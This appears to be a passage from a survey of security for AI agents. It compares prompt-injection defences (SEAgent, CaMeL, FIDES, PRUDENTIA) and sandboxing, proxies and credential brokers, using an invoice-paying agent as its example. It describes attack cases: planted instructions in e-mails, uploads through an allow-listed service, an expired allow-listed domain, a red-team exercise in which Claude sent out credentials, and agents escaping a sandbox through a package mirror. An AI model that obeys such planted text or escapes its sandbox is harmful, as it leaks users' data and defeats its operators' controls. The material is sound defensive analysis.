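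Much of the remaining error came from permissions that were too broad. The "read the database" permission, which covers both harmless and confidential records, accounted for a third of the remaining excess risk. Noyan concludes that splitting such permissions would help more than improving the classifier. That is plausible, but someone would have to define and maintain the finer permissions.

The rules against risky combinations removed nothing extra while the classifier was working. When Noyan removed the classifier to test the rules as a backup, they reduced the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. The finance department's ceiling was not reduced, because the fictional company's policy lets finance staff read the database and write to auditors, so this layer would not protect an accounts agent there. Nearly all the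 blocked tasks needed only one half of a forbidden pair. Checking for the combination at the moment of use might therefore avoid blocking them, but Noyan has not tested that.

All 600 tasks were harmless, so these figures measure how closely the permissions fit the tasks, not how well the system withstands attack. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too many permissions if an attacker influences the task description. The accounts agent would be exposed to this risk if the company used each supplier's e-mail as the task description, because the supplier would then be helping to choose the agent's permissions.

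### Rules that follow information

Some harm comes from steps that are each permitted. In Errico's example, an agent is allowed to read customer records and to send e-mail, and it does one right after the other. A policy that checks each request separately allows both.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) addresses this with SEAgent, a framework that uses mandatory access control, meaning that a central policy applies regardless of what the agent or its user wants. The operator first labels every tool, for instance by whether it reads or writes, how sensitive its effects are and whether its output comes from an unfiltered source. As the agent works, SEAgent maps where information has travelled and checks the map against its rules before each tool call. One rule blocks any fairly sensitive write or command after the agent has read unfiltered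 outside text.

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps each tool in a separate compartment. On AgentDojo, a collection of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against the unprotected agent, 0.8% against IsolateGPT and never against SEAgent. On a second benchmark, they put the planted text in a document database that the agent consulted. Attacks succeeded in 50% to 80% of cases against the unprotected agent, and in 43% to 55% against IsolateGPT when the text reached its planning model. SEAgent again stopped them all. Checking SEAgent's rules took less than a hundredth of a second.

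Fixed rules don't depend on an attack's wording, so the zeros are more believable than a filter's would be. But the zeros depend on the labels being correct. Ji and colleagues also wrote the rules themselves, with these kinds of attack in mind. They worked through only one case of an agent attacking another, and they switched the rules off when measuring how well SEAgent handles teams of agents.

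Ji and colleagues used a third benchmark to measure SEAgent's false-positive rate, the share of harmless tasks it blocked. The rate was zero for tasks that used one or two tools and 5% for tasks that used more. Both wrongly blocked tasks involved consulting Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered". Ji and colleagues suggest that a real operator could label it as trusted. That would prevent these false alarms, but it would also remove the protection against malicious edits, since anyone can edit Wikipedia.

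The accounts agent would do much worse. The rule would block all 200 invoices, because each begins with a supplier's e-mail, which is unfiltered outside text, and ends with a payment, which is a sensitive write. The company could have SEAgent ask a person instead, but that would mean 200 questions a day. SEAgent also offers an "always allow" button that creates a permanent exception, and a busy clerk would probably soon press it. A better solution is to keep the e-mail's text away from whatever chooses the payment.

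Ji and colleagues group SEAgent with Progent, an earlier framework that also enforces written policies by fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. Both can check the details of a tool call, such as the address in a web request. Ji and colleagues say that frameworks of this kind often judge each call alone and miss what happens across long conversations or between agents. They didn't test Progent, so we can't tell from their results which works better. The pseudocode for the accounts agent is closer to Progent's simpler style, which suits a task where the danger lies in the supplier, the account and the amount.

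The three designs rest on different assumptions.

| Design | What it examines | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Noyan's permission scoping | The task description, before work starts | The description, the classifier, and the software that assigns tasks and issues credentials |
| SEAgent | The route that information took before each tool call | The tools, their labels, and the agent itself while no hostile text reaches it |
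| Progent | The tool call and its details | The written policy and the program that enforces it |

For SEAgent, Ji and colleagues assume that an agent exceeds its permissions only when an attacker prompts it to, which excludes some common failures. SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, so an overeager agent that has read no outside text could still unlock a supplier's record. A policy that denies actions by default would stop it.

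### Least agency

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has been promoting "least agency". *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* explains that least privilege limits what an agent can access, while least agency also covers what the agent does with that access and how closely a person supervises it. The news site ForkLog reports that Anthropic's zero trust guide also uses the term, for strict limits on an agent's actions, how often it makes calls and which areas it can reach.

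Under least privilege, the accounts agent may read the printing firm's contract because the invoice requires it. But least privilege alone doesn't stop it from reading the contract 500 times or starting 30 sub-agents. Least agency would add limits for each invoice of, say, three contract lookups, one payment and one sub-agent. An agent that has gone wrong would often exceed these limits, which are enough for almost any legitimate task.

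The two ideas overlap, since the $10,000 balance could count as either. Least agency reduces the harm from misuse of a legitimate permission by giving the agent fewer chances to misuse it. It doesn't help if the agent makes only one payment and that payment is wrong.

### Guidance from Microsoft, Anthropic and NIST

The frameworks companies are most likely to consult contain recommendations but very little measurement. Microsoft's *New tools and guidance* announced the company's version of zero trust for AI in 2026, which applies the familiar principles of verifying explicitly, using least privilege and assuming breach. Microsoft's zero trust workshop now includes a section on AI and covers 700 controls in 116 groups. The announcement gives no figures on how many attacks these controls have stopped. The list also shows how much companies have to maintain, although much of it concerns ordinary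 networks and devices. Microsoft planned to release an automated assessment for AI in summer 2026.

Anthropic's guide, published on 27 May 2026, recommends granting permissions task by task and sorts its advice into three tiers by an organisation's maturity and risk tolerance. ForkLog reports that, at the entry tier, each running agent gets its own cryptographic identity and short-lived credentials, and the system denies access by default and assigns permissions by role. *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide*, by the security vendor Pomerium, quotes the guide's prediction that each tier's requirements will move down a level as the field develops. Noyan's experiment suggests that role-based permissions are only a first step, because the department ceiling alone left 72% of the risk points in place. Anthropic's announcement reports no tests of the framework.

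*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes that NIST build example systems in its laboratories with commercially available products and publish a practical guide. The project would cover agents inside an organisation but not those that arrive from untrusted outside sources. Most of the difficult matters appear in the paper as questions to the public, including how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

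The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), summarizes the comments and still accepts new ones. A draft project description has not yet appeared, so the practical guide probably won't be available soon.

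Companies can improve their credentials without waiting for it. NIST's specialists say that existing standards already support short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials that work only for the service they were issued for. Many websites use the most familiar of these standards, OAuth 2.0, when a person lets one application into an account held with another. The accounts agent could have 15-minute credentials now, though the company would still have to write its own rules about suppliers and amounts.

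## Keeping untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions

A rule like SEAgent's, which blocks sensitive actions once the agent has read outside text, would stop the accounts agent from paying anyone. The company instead needs a design in which a supplier's e-mail can provide facts, such as the amount due, but cannot determine the agent's next tool call. Several published designs do this, and in tests they stop nearly all planted instructions, but agents using them tend to complete fewer ordinary tasks.

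### Why models mix instructions with data

Databases have had a similar problem since the 1990s. A website would build a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed into a form, so a visitor could type text that the database ran as part of the command. This attack is called SQL injection. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text only as a value.

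In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that language models have no equivalent of the cure for SQL injection. A database handles commands and values differently, but a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. The program that runs an agent can record which message came from the user and which from a tool. But, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, it joins them into a single string before the model processes them. For example, if a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, the model receives both requests in the same stream of text.

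David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable" deputy. Passing the permission along with the file name could fix Hardy's compiler, but David C doubts that a model can be fixed in a comparable way. This is a judgement about current models, not a proof. He recommends using ordinary, predictable software to limit what the system can do. He also repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a supplier can submit an invoice and ask for its bank details to be changed but cannot edit the supplier register, so an agent that has just read the supplier's e-mail shouldn't be able to edit the register either.

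### What filters and training achieve

An input filter is a program, often a small language model, that removes or flags incoming text that looks like a planted instruction. Developers can also train the agent's own model to give less weight to instructions in documents, or mark outside text to make it stand out. David C thinks these measures are worth having because they make attacks harder. He is wary of products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether, and of lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always find another wording.

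The benefit of defences against prompt injection varies a good deal between tests. *The Devil in the Context* (2026), which classifies these attacks, tested several defences on newly generated cases. Attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against an undefended agent and 7.5% with either of two filters. The agent could complete 90% of its tasks with one filter but only 40% with the other. A model trained to resist injection did no better than the undefended agent. *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, compared related models with the ordinary models they were built from and found a measurable improvement from the training.

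*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that filters that stopped most of a benchmark's fixed attacks often let many more through once the attacker could revise the attack text based on the results. Filters also remove text that the agent needs. Two of the filters tested reduced the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model.

Better detection would not solve the whole problem. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves to the content the agent reads. A user who asks the agent to change an address and gives the new one leaves nothing to the content. A user who says "pay the bill in this file" leaves the amount and the payee to the file, and one who says "do everything on my to-do list" leaves even the choice of action to the list. Against an undefended agent, fixed attacks succeeded 88% of the time on tasks that left the action open, compared with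 64% and 43% on the other two kinds. A filter cannot detect a planted to-do item that looks like any other. The accounts agent's ten daily requests for new bank details pose a similar problem, because an honest request and a fraudulent one may be worded identically.

### Fixing the plan before reading

The simplest design has the agent choose its actions before it reads anything untrusted. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this plan-then-execute. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. The plan has two tool calls, one to read the calendar and one to e-mail the boss, with the address already filled in. A sentence planted in a calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change what the e-mail says.

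The accounts agent would plan to read the e-mail, look up the contract and prepare a payment. An instruction in the e-mail to edit the supplier's record would have no effect, because the plan doesn't include that step. But if the model that reads the e-mail also fills in the payment details, a planted sentence can still change the account and the amount.

### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

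Willison proposed a stricter separation in 2023. A planning model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls but never sees untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, passes material between the two models without showing the planning model its contents.

1. The planning model requests the supplier's message. The orchestrator stores the message under the name EMAIL and tells the planning model only that EMAIL now exists.
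2. The planning model asks for the amount due in EMAIL. The quarantined model reads the message and answers, and the orchestrator stores the answer as AMOUNT.
3. The planning model requests a payment of AMOUNT. The orchestrator inserts the actual number as it makes the call.

A planted instruction can make the quarantined model return the wrong amount, but that model has no tools to call, and the instruction never reaches the planning model.

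### CaMeL: a plan written as code

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, developed this idea into a system called CaMeL in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The planning model writes the whole plan as a Python program, using only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. A special interpreter then runs the program, tracking the sources of every value and checking each tool call against a security policy.

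A first attempt at the program for one invoice might look like this, with the supplier's identity coming from the company's own invoice program:

```
email    = read_email(invoice)
amount   = quarantined_model("What amount is due?", email)
account  = quarantined_model("Which account should we pay?", email)
contract = read_contract(supplier)

if amount <= contract.price:
    prepare_payment(supplier, account, amount)
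```

Now suppose that the e-mail gives a new bank account.

1. The interpreter labels the e-mail "untrusted", because anyone can write to the inbox.
2. The account number comes from the e-mail, so it receives the same label. So does the amount. Passing through the quarantined model doesn't remove the label.
3. Before preparing the payment, the interpreter checks the policy. The policy refuses any payment to an account that is not on the register for this supplier.
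4. The new account is not on the register, so no payment is prepared and the invoice goes to a person.

The register check would have refused this payment even without labels. The label protects the register itself. If another task tried to save the new account number there, a rule against writing untrusted values to the register would block the write, so the attacker could not add an account and then have money paid into it.

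A better program would take the account number from the register, so that the 190 routine invoices could go through. But the amount has to come from the e-mail, so a policy that accepted only trusted values would block all 200 payments. The company therefore has to allow an untrusted amount up to the price in the contract.

CaMeL also needs more preparation than an ordinary agent. The planning model writes code to handle each tool's output without seeing that output, so someone must describe the format beforehand.

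### FIDES: labels that limit where information can go

Microsoft's FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, uses information-flow control. This older security technique attaches labels to data and limits where labelled data can go. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label in each case. Anything derived partly from untrusted text is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only the people on both lists may read a summary of the two:

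{Ann, Bob, Carla} ∩ {Bob, Carla, Dev} = {Bob, Carla}.

Two basic policies use these labels. The first permits a consequential action only if trusted information led to it. The second permits a message only if every recipient may read everything in it. The second policy limits what a prompt injection can leak, though it doesn't prevent the injection itself. For example, the accounts agent could not send one supplier's contract price to another supplier, even if a planted sentence caused it to try.

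The planning model in FIDES chooses one step at a time, rather than writing a complete plan at the start. The system hides untrusted results in named variables. The model can open a variable if it needs to, but its whole context becomes untrusted and the policy blocks consequential actions from that point on.

The model can also ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice among eight options carries three. Neither is enough to hold an instruction, so the company may decide to let the next step depend on the answer. The accounts agent could ask whether an e-mail requests a change of bank details and send every "yes" to a person. An attacker might force a false "no" but would gain little, because the payment would go to the account already on file.

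### Results on AgentDojo

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. Testers count how often planted instructions achieve the attacker's goal and, usually in separate runs, how many ordinary tasks the agent completes.

Reruns by other researchers show CaMeL to be very secure but less able to complete ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, ran CaMeL's released software on 629 attack cases, and none succeeded. CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%), compared with 59 (61%) for SecureClaw. The adapter needed to connect CaMeL to the benchmark may have affected the result. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested undefended agents built on five models, the agents completed 23% to 89% of the same tasks, though the difference in models makes this a rough comparison.

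Ma and colleagues compared CaMeL with undefended agents built on the same models and reached a similar conclusion. CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most. On the new cases in *The Devil in the Context*, CaMeL lowered the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5%, but agents using it completed only 27.5% of the tasks.

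Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o agents with and without FIDES. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and none against FIDES. The share of tasks completed, averaged equally across the four settings, was 84% without FIDES and 50% with it. In banking, the setting closest to the accounts agent's work, it fell from 99% to 53%. Many of those failures were intended, because the tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. With its policies switched off, FIDES let 21 attacks through, so hiding text in variables was not enough to stop every attack.

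Policies made an even larger difference when *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL. Without policies, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. Adding them stopped every attack, but task completion fell sharply. The paper reports that a newer system, RANDORI, achieves near-perfect security without this loss. If independent tests confirm this, much of the trade-off described above comes from the early designs rather than the approach itself.

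### What CaMeL and FIDES guarantee

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a tool call to the program and that no call violates the policy. Untrusted text can still influence which existing branch runs. In the invoice program, the untrusted amount determines whether the agent prepares a payment, but both outcomes were in the program before it ran.

The guarantee holds only if the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, the labels are correct, and the interpreter has no exploitable flaws. It doesn't cover planted text that the user pastes into the request, or a malicious tool description. FIDES makes similar assumptions. It also doesn't prevent someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, from inferring something about confidential data.

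Wrong data can pass through a permitted plan. A planted sentence can make a summary of three e-mails come out empty, or raise a $4,000 bill to $5,000 if the contract allows $5,000. The policy can also be wrong. If a clerk adds a fraudulent account to the register, that account becomes a permitted destination. Information-flow control won't correct the planning model's own mistakes either. The model could write a program that pays an invoice twice, and the interpreter would run it unless the policy forbids it.

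A plan meant to keep untrusted text from controlling the agent can end up giving it that control. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In the *LLMbda Calculus* reruns, the planning model sometimes wrote a program that read each instruction from the file and called the matching tool. With policies off, this let two attacks succeed. A similar case accounts for one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation, and CaMeL's designers consider it outside the threats they set out to stop. (In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, which the benchmark wrongly counted as obeying it.) *The LLMbda Calculus* argues that such cases show a general limit of information-flow defences, since several independent systems fail on them. That seems right, because when a user tells an agent to obey a document, a label cannot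 show which of the document's instructions the user would have wanted.

### When one protected agent instructs another

The guarantee also fails when agents pass text to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system from three CaMeL agents, one to query a database, one to send messages and one to coordinate them. The database agent and the coordinator both treated the database's contents as untrusted. But the coordinator then included a summary of those contents in its request to the messaging agent, which treats anything from the coordinator as a user's instruction. The untrusted text therefore became trusted, and the messaging agent sent job applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted text.

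The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request between agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. A parameterised query separates instructions from data in much the same way. On a version of AgentDojo rebuilt for teams of agents, with no extra policies, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, averaged over five models. The figure was 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and all the successful attacks in that setup involved text passing between agents. No attacks succeeded against multi-CaMeL.

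The accounts agent's contract reader needs the same treatment. It should return a price of $9,900 as a labelled value, and the accounts agent should never paste the reader's report into its next instruction.

### Work in which the text has to decide

Some tasks can't be planned before the agent starts reading. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises a bug report, discovers that it depends on another report, and decides to read that one too. The user would probably want this, but it means outside text has changed what the agent does.

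CaMeL and FIDES are harder to apply to agents that operate a screen, because they assume tools with clear meanings, such as "prepare payment", while these agents click and type. One click may open a help page and another may send money, so a rule about clicks is almost meaningless. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate, which instead checks the requests a browser sends to websites, because these show what a click does.

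*INFUSE* found a similar problem with typed commands. It tested a simplified, CaMeL-style check on the commands that agents ran, and attacks succeeded about as often as before. The result applies only to this adaptation of CaMeL, but it suggests that applying the principle to a different kind of agent is not easy.

One reply from the designers is that a screen-operating agent often doesn't need to read what strangers have written. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested PRUDENTIA, Microsoft's successor to FIDES, on simulated versions of the websites Reddit and GitLab. PRUDENTIA hid the text of posts but left buttons and menus visible. Attacks diverted an undefended agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and the model. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agent. However,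 the tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, neither of which required reading the hidden text.

If the text does matter, PRUDENTIA can prompt a person to endorse it. Suppose an e-mail lists ten jobs. Once the person endorses the e-mail, the agent can do all ten, whereas approving each action would take ten decisions. But if an attacker has planted an eleventh job in the e-mail, one careless endorsement lets the agent do that too.

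Kolluri and colleagues also object to how earlier studies measured how much these defences hinder agents. Those studies required the defended agent to work without help and let the undefended agent act without restriction. In practice, many companies make an undefended agent ask permission before every consequential action. The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks each kind of agent completed without any human approval, using OpenAI's o3-mini model.

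| Agent | Tasks completed without human approval |
|---|---|
| Undefended agent that must ask before every consequential action | 24% |
| The same agent with labels and policies | 36% |
| FIDES | 50% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59% |

The objection is fair for a company that would otherwise require all those approvals, but less persuasive for one that already lets its agent act alone, which would mainly notice the unfinished tasks. Kolluri and colleagues also make clear that passing a policy check removes only the security reason for asking a person to approve an action. The agent may still have misunderstood the request.

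Another reply is that these defenses interfere less with task completion when the models are better. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by 22 percentage points on average, but by 13 points for the two strongest models. FIDES also improved with a stronger model, completing 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1 and 41% with GPT-4o. However, the security benefit is harder to see with strong models, since an undefended system built on GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the test with teams of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt would probably do better, because large-scale testing with adaptive attacks has succeeded against every frontier model it has covered.

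### Choosing a pattern

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable security guarantees. They suggest deciding in advance which capabilities to give up, and they describe six design patterns that can be combined.

| Pattern | Suitable task | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A customer service chatbot that links to the right settings page | Reacting to what an action returns |
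| Plan-then-execute: the model lists its tool calls before reading untrusted text | Sending today's calendar to a colleague | Changing the plan because of what it reads |
| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and a further step combines the answers | Screening CVs or recommending products from many reviews | Weighing the full text of several documents together |
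| Dual model: one model plans and another reads | A booking assistant | Letting the planning model see the content |
| Code-then-execute: the model writes a program, as in CaMeL | An e-mail and calendar assistant with well-documented tools | Taking steps that the program doesn't include |
| Context minimisation: software deletes the user's words once the model has turned them into a query | A chatbot that answers questions about medicines | Using the user's exact wording in the reply |

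Map-reduce is useful when any one of many documents might be hostile. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and e-mail them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files and also sends the e-mail, instructions in a single malicious file can make it send something else. If a separate model reads each file and returns only yes or no, a malicious file can at most be misclassified as an invoice.

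The accounts agent's work is so repetitive that the company doesn't need a model to plan it. A programmer can write the plan once, with a quarantined model reading each e-mail and returning an amount and a yes or no about bank details. The result is barely an agent, but planted text can affect only how much the company pays, up to the contract price, and whether a person looks at the invoice. The system is also less flexible, so a supplier who asks to split a bill between two orders, or to deduct last month's overpayment, must wait for a clerk to read the e-mail.

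## Isolating where the agent runs and what it can reach

The controls described so far apply to tool calls, but dangerous code can run without making one. For example, most suppliers attach their invoices as PDF files, and a flaw in the program that opens them could let a malformed file run its own code. That code would bypass the model and the payment policy, and could use anything the machine allows. Agents designed to write and run their own programs create the same problem. A sandbox limits the damage, but how much depends on what it shares with its host machine and what it can reach over the network.

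### Five levels of isolation

Every operating system has a kernel, the central program that controls memory, files and network connections. Other programs send it requests called system calls, and sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles them.

| Level | What the sandbox shares with the host | What an escape needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel, and any files the policy leaves open | A kernel flaw or a gap in the policy | Almost no delay, but somebody has to maintain the policy |
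| Container | The kernel | One kernel flaw or a careless setting | A short start-up, and images to keep up to date |
| User-space kernel | A small part of the kernel | A flaw in the substitute kernel, and usually another in the host's | Slower system calls, and some incompatible programs |
| Micro virtual machine | The processor and the program that runs the virtual machine | A flaw in that program or in the processor | A fraction of a second to start, and a second kernel to update |
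| Separate hardware | Only the network and any services both machines use | A flaw in one of those services, or a file that somebody carries across | Another computer to buy, update and reset |

With operating-system restrictions, the agent's programs run directly on the host, and the kernel blocks any action that a written policy doesn't allow. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) says that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, uses this method on users' own computers. *Sandlock* (2026) presents a similar tool for Linux that is meant to start in under 10 milliseconds. It argues that setting up a container or a virtual machine can be excessive for code that runs for 50 milliseconds.

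A container gives a program its own view of the files and processes, but the program still uses the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on the Kubernetes platform, warns that a single kernel flaw is enough for a program to escape. It recommends stronger isolation for agents that run code they have generated. One option is gVisor, a user-space kernel (an ordinary program that handles a container's system calls in place of the host's kernel). gVisor adds some delay, but this matters little to an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model. In the healthcare system described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so the delay per connection was at most 1% of the model's response time.

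A micro virtual machine is a stripped-down simulated computer with its own kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system for running agents, uses one called Firecracker, which starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds. If each start takes 300 milliseconds, starting a new machine for each of the accounts agent's 200 daily invoices takes 200 × 0.3 = 60 seconds. Amazon's cloud service already uses Firecracker to run customers' code, according to *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a micro virtual machine sandbox for Macs.

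The table is ordered by how the systems are built, not by a count of escapes. *SideKernel* accepts that containers are weaker than micro virtual machines but leaves open how the Mac's built-in restrictions compare, since processes under those restrictions share the host's kernel but that kernel also enforces a policy on them. Implementation quality also matters. Anthropic found that the standard isolation software held up in all its products and that the failures came from code its own engineers had written around it. That is a good reason to use an established sandbox rather than build one.

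Besides slowing start-up, strong isolation can make an agent less reliable and harder to monitor. Anthropic first ran the whole of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, inside a virtual machine. Whenever the machine failed to start, the product was unusable, so the engineers moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine, which now isolates only the code the agent executes. Customers' security teams also complained that their software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, though it admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

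For the accounts agent, a micro virtual machine is probably worth the minute a day it takes. The agent would run and attachments would be opened inside it, while the payment limits, the supplier register and the logs stay on other machines.

### Refusing network traffic by default

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs limits on both files and the network, because each depends on the other. A compromised agent with an open internet connection can send out any secret it can read. If only its network access is limited, it can tamper with the system around it until it gains that access.

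A cautious design for egress, the traffic leaving the sandbox, has four parts.

1. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet or the company network. Its only connection leads to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes requests on.
2. The proxy refuses every destination that is not on a short list.
3. For destinations on the list, the proxy also checks what the request would do. *Sandlock* can set rules by type of request and by the part of the service it addresses, so reading a record and changing it can have different rules.
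4. The proxy logs every request and decision somewhere the sandbox cannot write.

The accounts agent's list can be very short, because the company's invoice program can copy each e-mail into the sandbox before work starts.

| Destination | What the proxy lets through |
|---|---|
| The model provider | Requests to run the model on the company's own account |
| The contract database | Reading the contract for this invoice's supplier |
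| The payment system | Preparing a payment under this task's limit |
| Anything else | Nothing |

The proxy adds to the payment system's own checks and doesn't replace them.

An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why these limits should not depend on the model's judgement. A researcher on its internal attack team persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences in the model rely heavily on what the user wants, and here the user had apparently asked for the credentials to be sent. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the leak, by blocking the outside address and keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach.

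### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

A credential broker keeps keys out of the sandbox by holding them itself and adding one to a request only after the request passes the checks. The broker is often part of the proxy.

When the accounts agent prepares a payment, it sends a request containing a placeholder, a meaningless string where the key should be. The broker confirms that the request is going to the payment system and is a permitted type, replaces the placeholder with the task's real key, and forwards the request. In *Tracekit Box*, the broker replaces the placeholder only for exact destinations and only in one specified part of the request. It blocks the placeholder or the real key if either appears elsewhere in traffic it can read. It also removes the key from responses, because a service might repeat it in an error message.

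Brokers can also check the content of a request. The online version of Claude Code gives the sandbox a limited credential that only the broker accepts. According to Anthropic, when the agent sends code to GitHub, the broker confirms that the code is going to the permitted branch and then attaches the real token.

Like short-lived credentials, a broker protects against theft but not against misuse of a permitted payment. It is also a very attractive target because it holds every key and has to decrypt the traffic it checks. It belongs in the trusted core, and the company should give it only the short-lived credentials each task needs.

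### Every permitted service joins the boundary

After a failure in Claude Cowork, Anthropic now prefers to treat each entry on an allow list as a grant of everything the agent can do at that destination, not just permission to send data there. The product's allow list included Anthropic's own service, because the agent can't work without the model. But the same service also stores files for any customer with an account. An outside researcher showed that a planted instruction could make Claude upload a user's files to somebody else's account. The proxy let the files through because the destination was on the allow list.

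Anthropic fixed this with a new proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session credential issued to that virtual machine. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. An attacker with full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy, so it's better to run this check outside the sandbox where possible.

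A permitted service can also have more access than the sandbox. Coding agents often download software packages through a mirror, a server inside the company that fetches packages from the internet and keeps copies. The mirror therefore has internet access that the sandbox lacks. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) warns that an agent that takes over such a service gains access to everything the service can reach, as happened when OpenAI's agents left their sandbox through a package service in July 2026.

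GitLab recommends four measures for package mirrors:

- block the functions that a downloading program never needs, such as administration and the renewal of credentials;
- let the mirror contact only the package registries it serves;
- raise an alarm at unusual traffic, such as long connections or large amounts of outgoing data;
- secure any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the public internet.

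The last measure is the most demanding because internal services rarely get that much attention. For the accounts agent, the company can avoid most of this work by installing the PDF reader and everything else the agent needs in the sandbox's starting image, so that it doesn't need a mirror.

### An expired domain on Salesforce's allow list

Allow lists can also become dangerous without anyone changing them. In July 2025, the security company Noma reported a flaw in Agentforce, a Salesforce platform for building agents that work with customer records. The flaw could let an outsider obtain those records even though Salesforce restricted where data could be sent. The Hacker News (2025) reports that one domain on the allow list had expired and was for sale for as little as $5. Because the list recorded only the domain's name, traffic to it was still allowed no matter who owned it.

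Noma, quoted by the news site Salesforce Ben, says the lapse created "a trusted exfiltration channel". Noma adds that Salesforce has since secured the domain again. In its statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce doesn't mention the domain but says it released patches that prevent agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

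Enforcing the list more strictly would not have blocked this domain, because the domain was on it. Somebody also has to keep the list accurate, and Noma says Salesforce's new controls are meant to do that too. Customers now do part of this work. Administrators have to add every outside domain their agents use or risk interruptions, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, and a hurried administrator may add too many.

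Even a correctly maintained allow-list entry can be broader than it looks. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, instructions for a newer product that removes web addresses by default, uses Google Docs as its example of an address to trust. Anyone can open a Google account, so that address can lead to anyone's document. Cowork's allow list had much the same weakness.

The company with the accounts agent could record an owner, a reason and a review date for each entry, delete entries nobody uses, and check regularly that every domain still belongs to the organisation it expects. This takes a few minutes for three destinations, but for three hundred it would take up a substantial part of someone's working time.

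### Separate files for every run

Information can also pass between runs of the agent without using the network. Suppose the runs for all 200 invoices share a folder for temporary files, and invoice 40 contains a malicious attachment. Code from the attachment can change the contract price that the run for invoice 41 is about to use. A shared cache creates the same risk if one run can save a file that the next will load. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a new sandbox for each session because one that persists from user to user can carry contamination between them.

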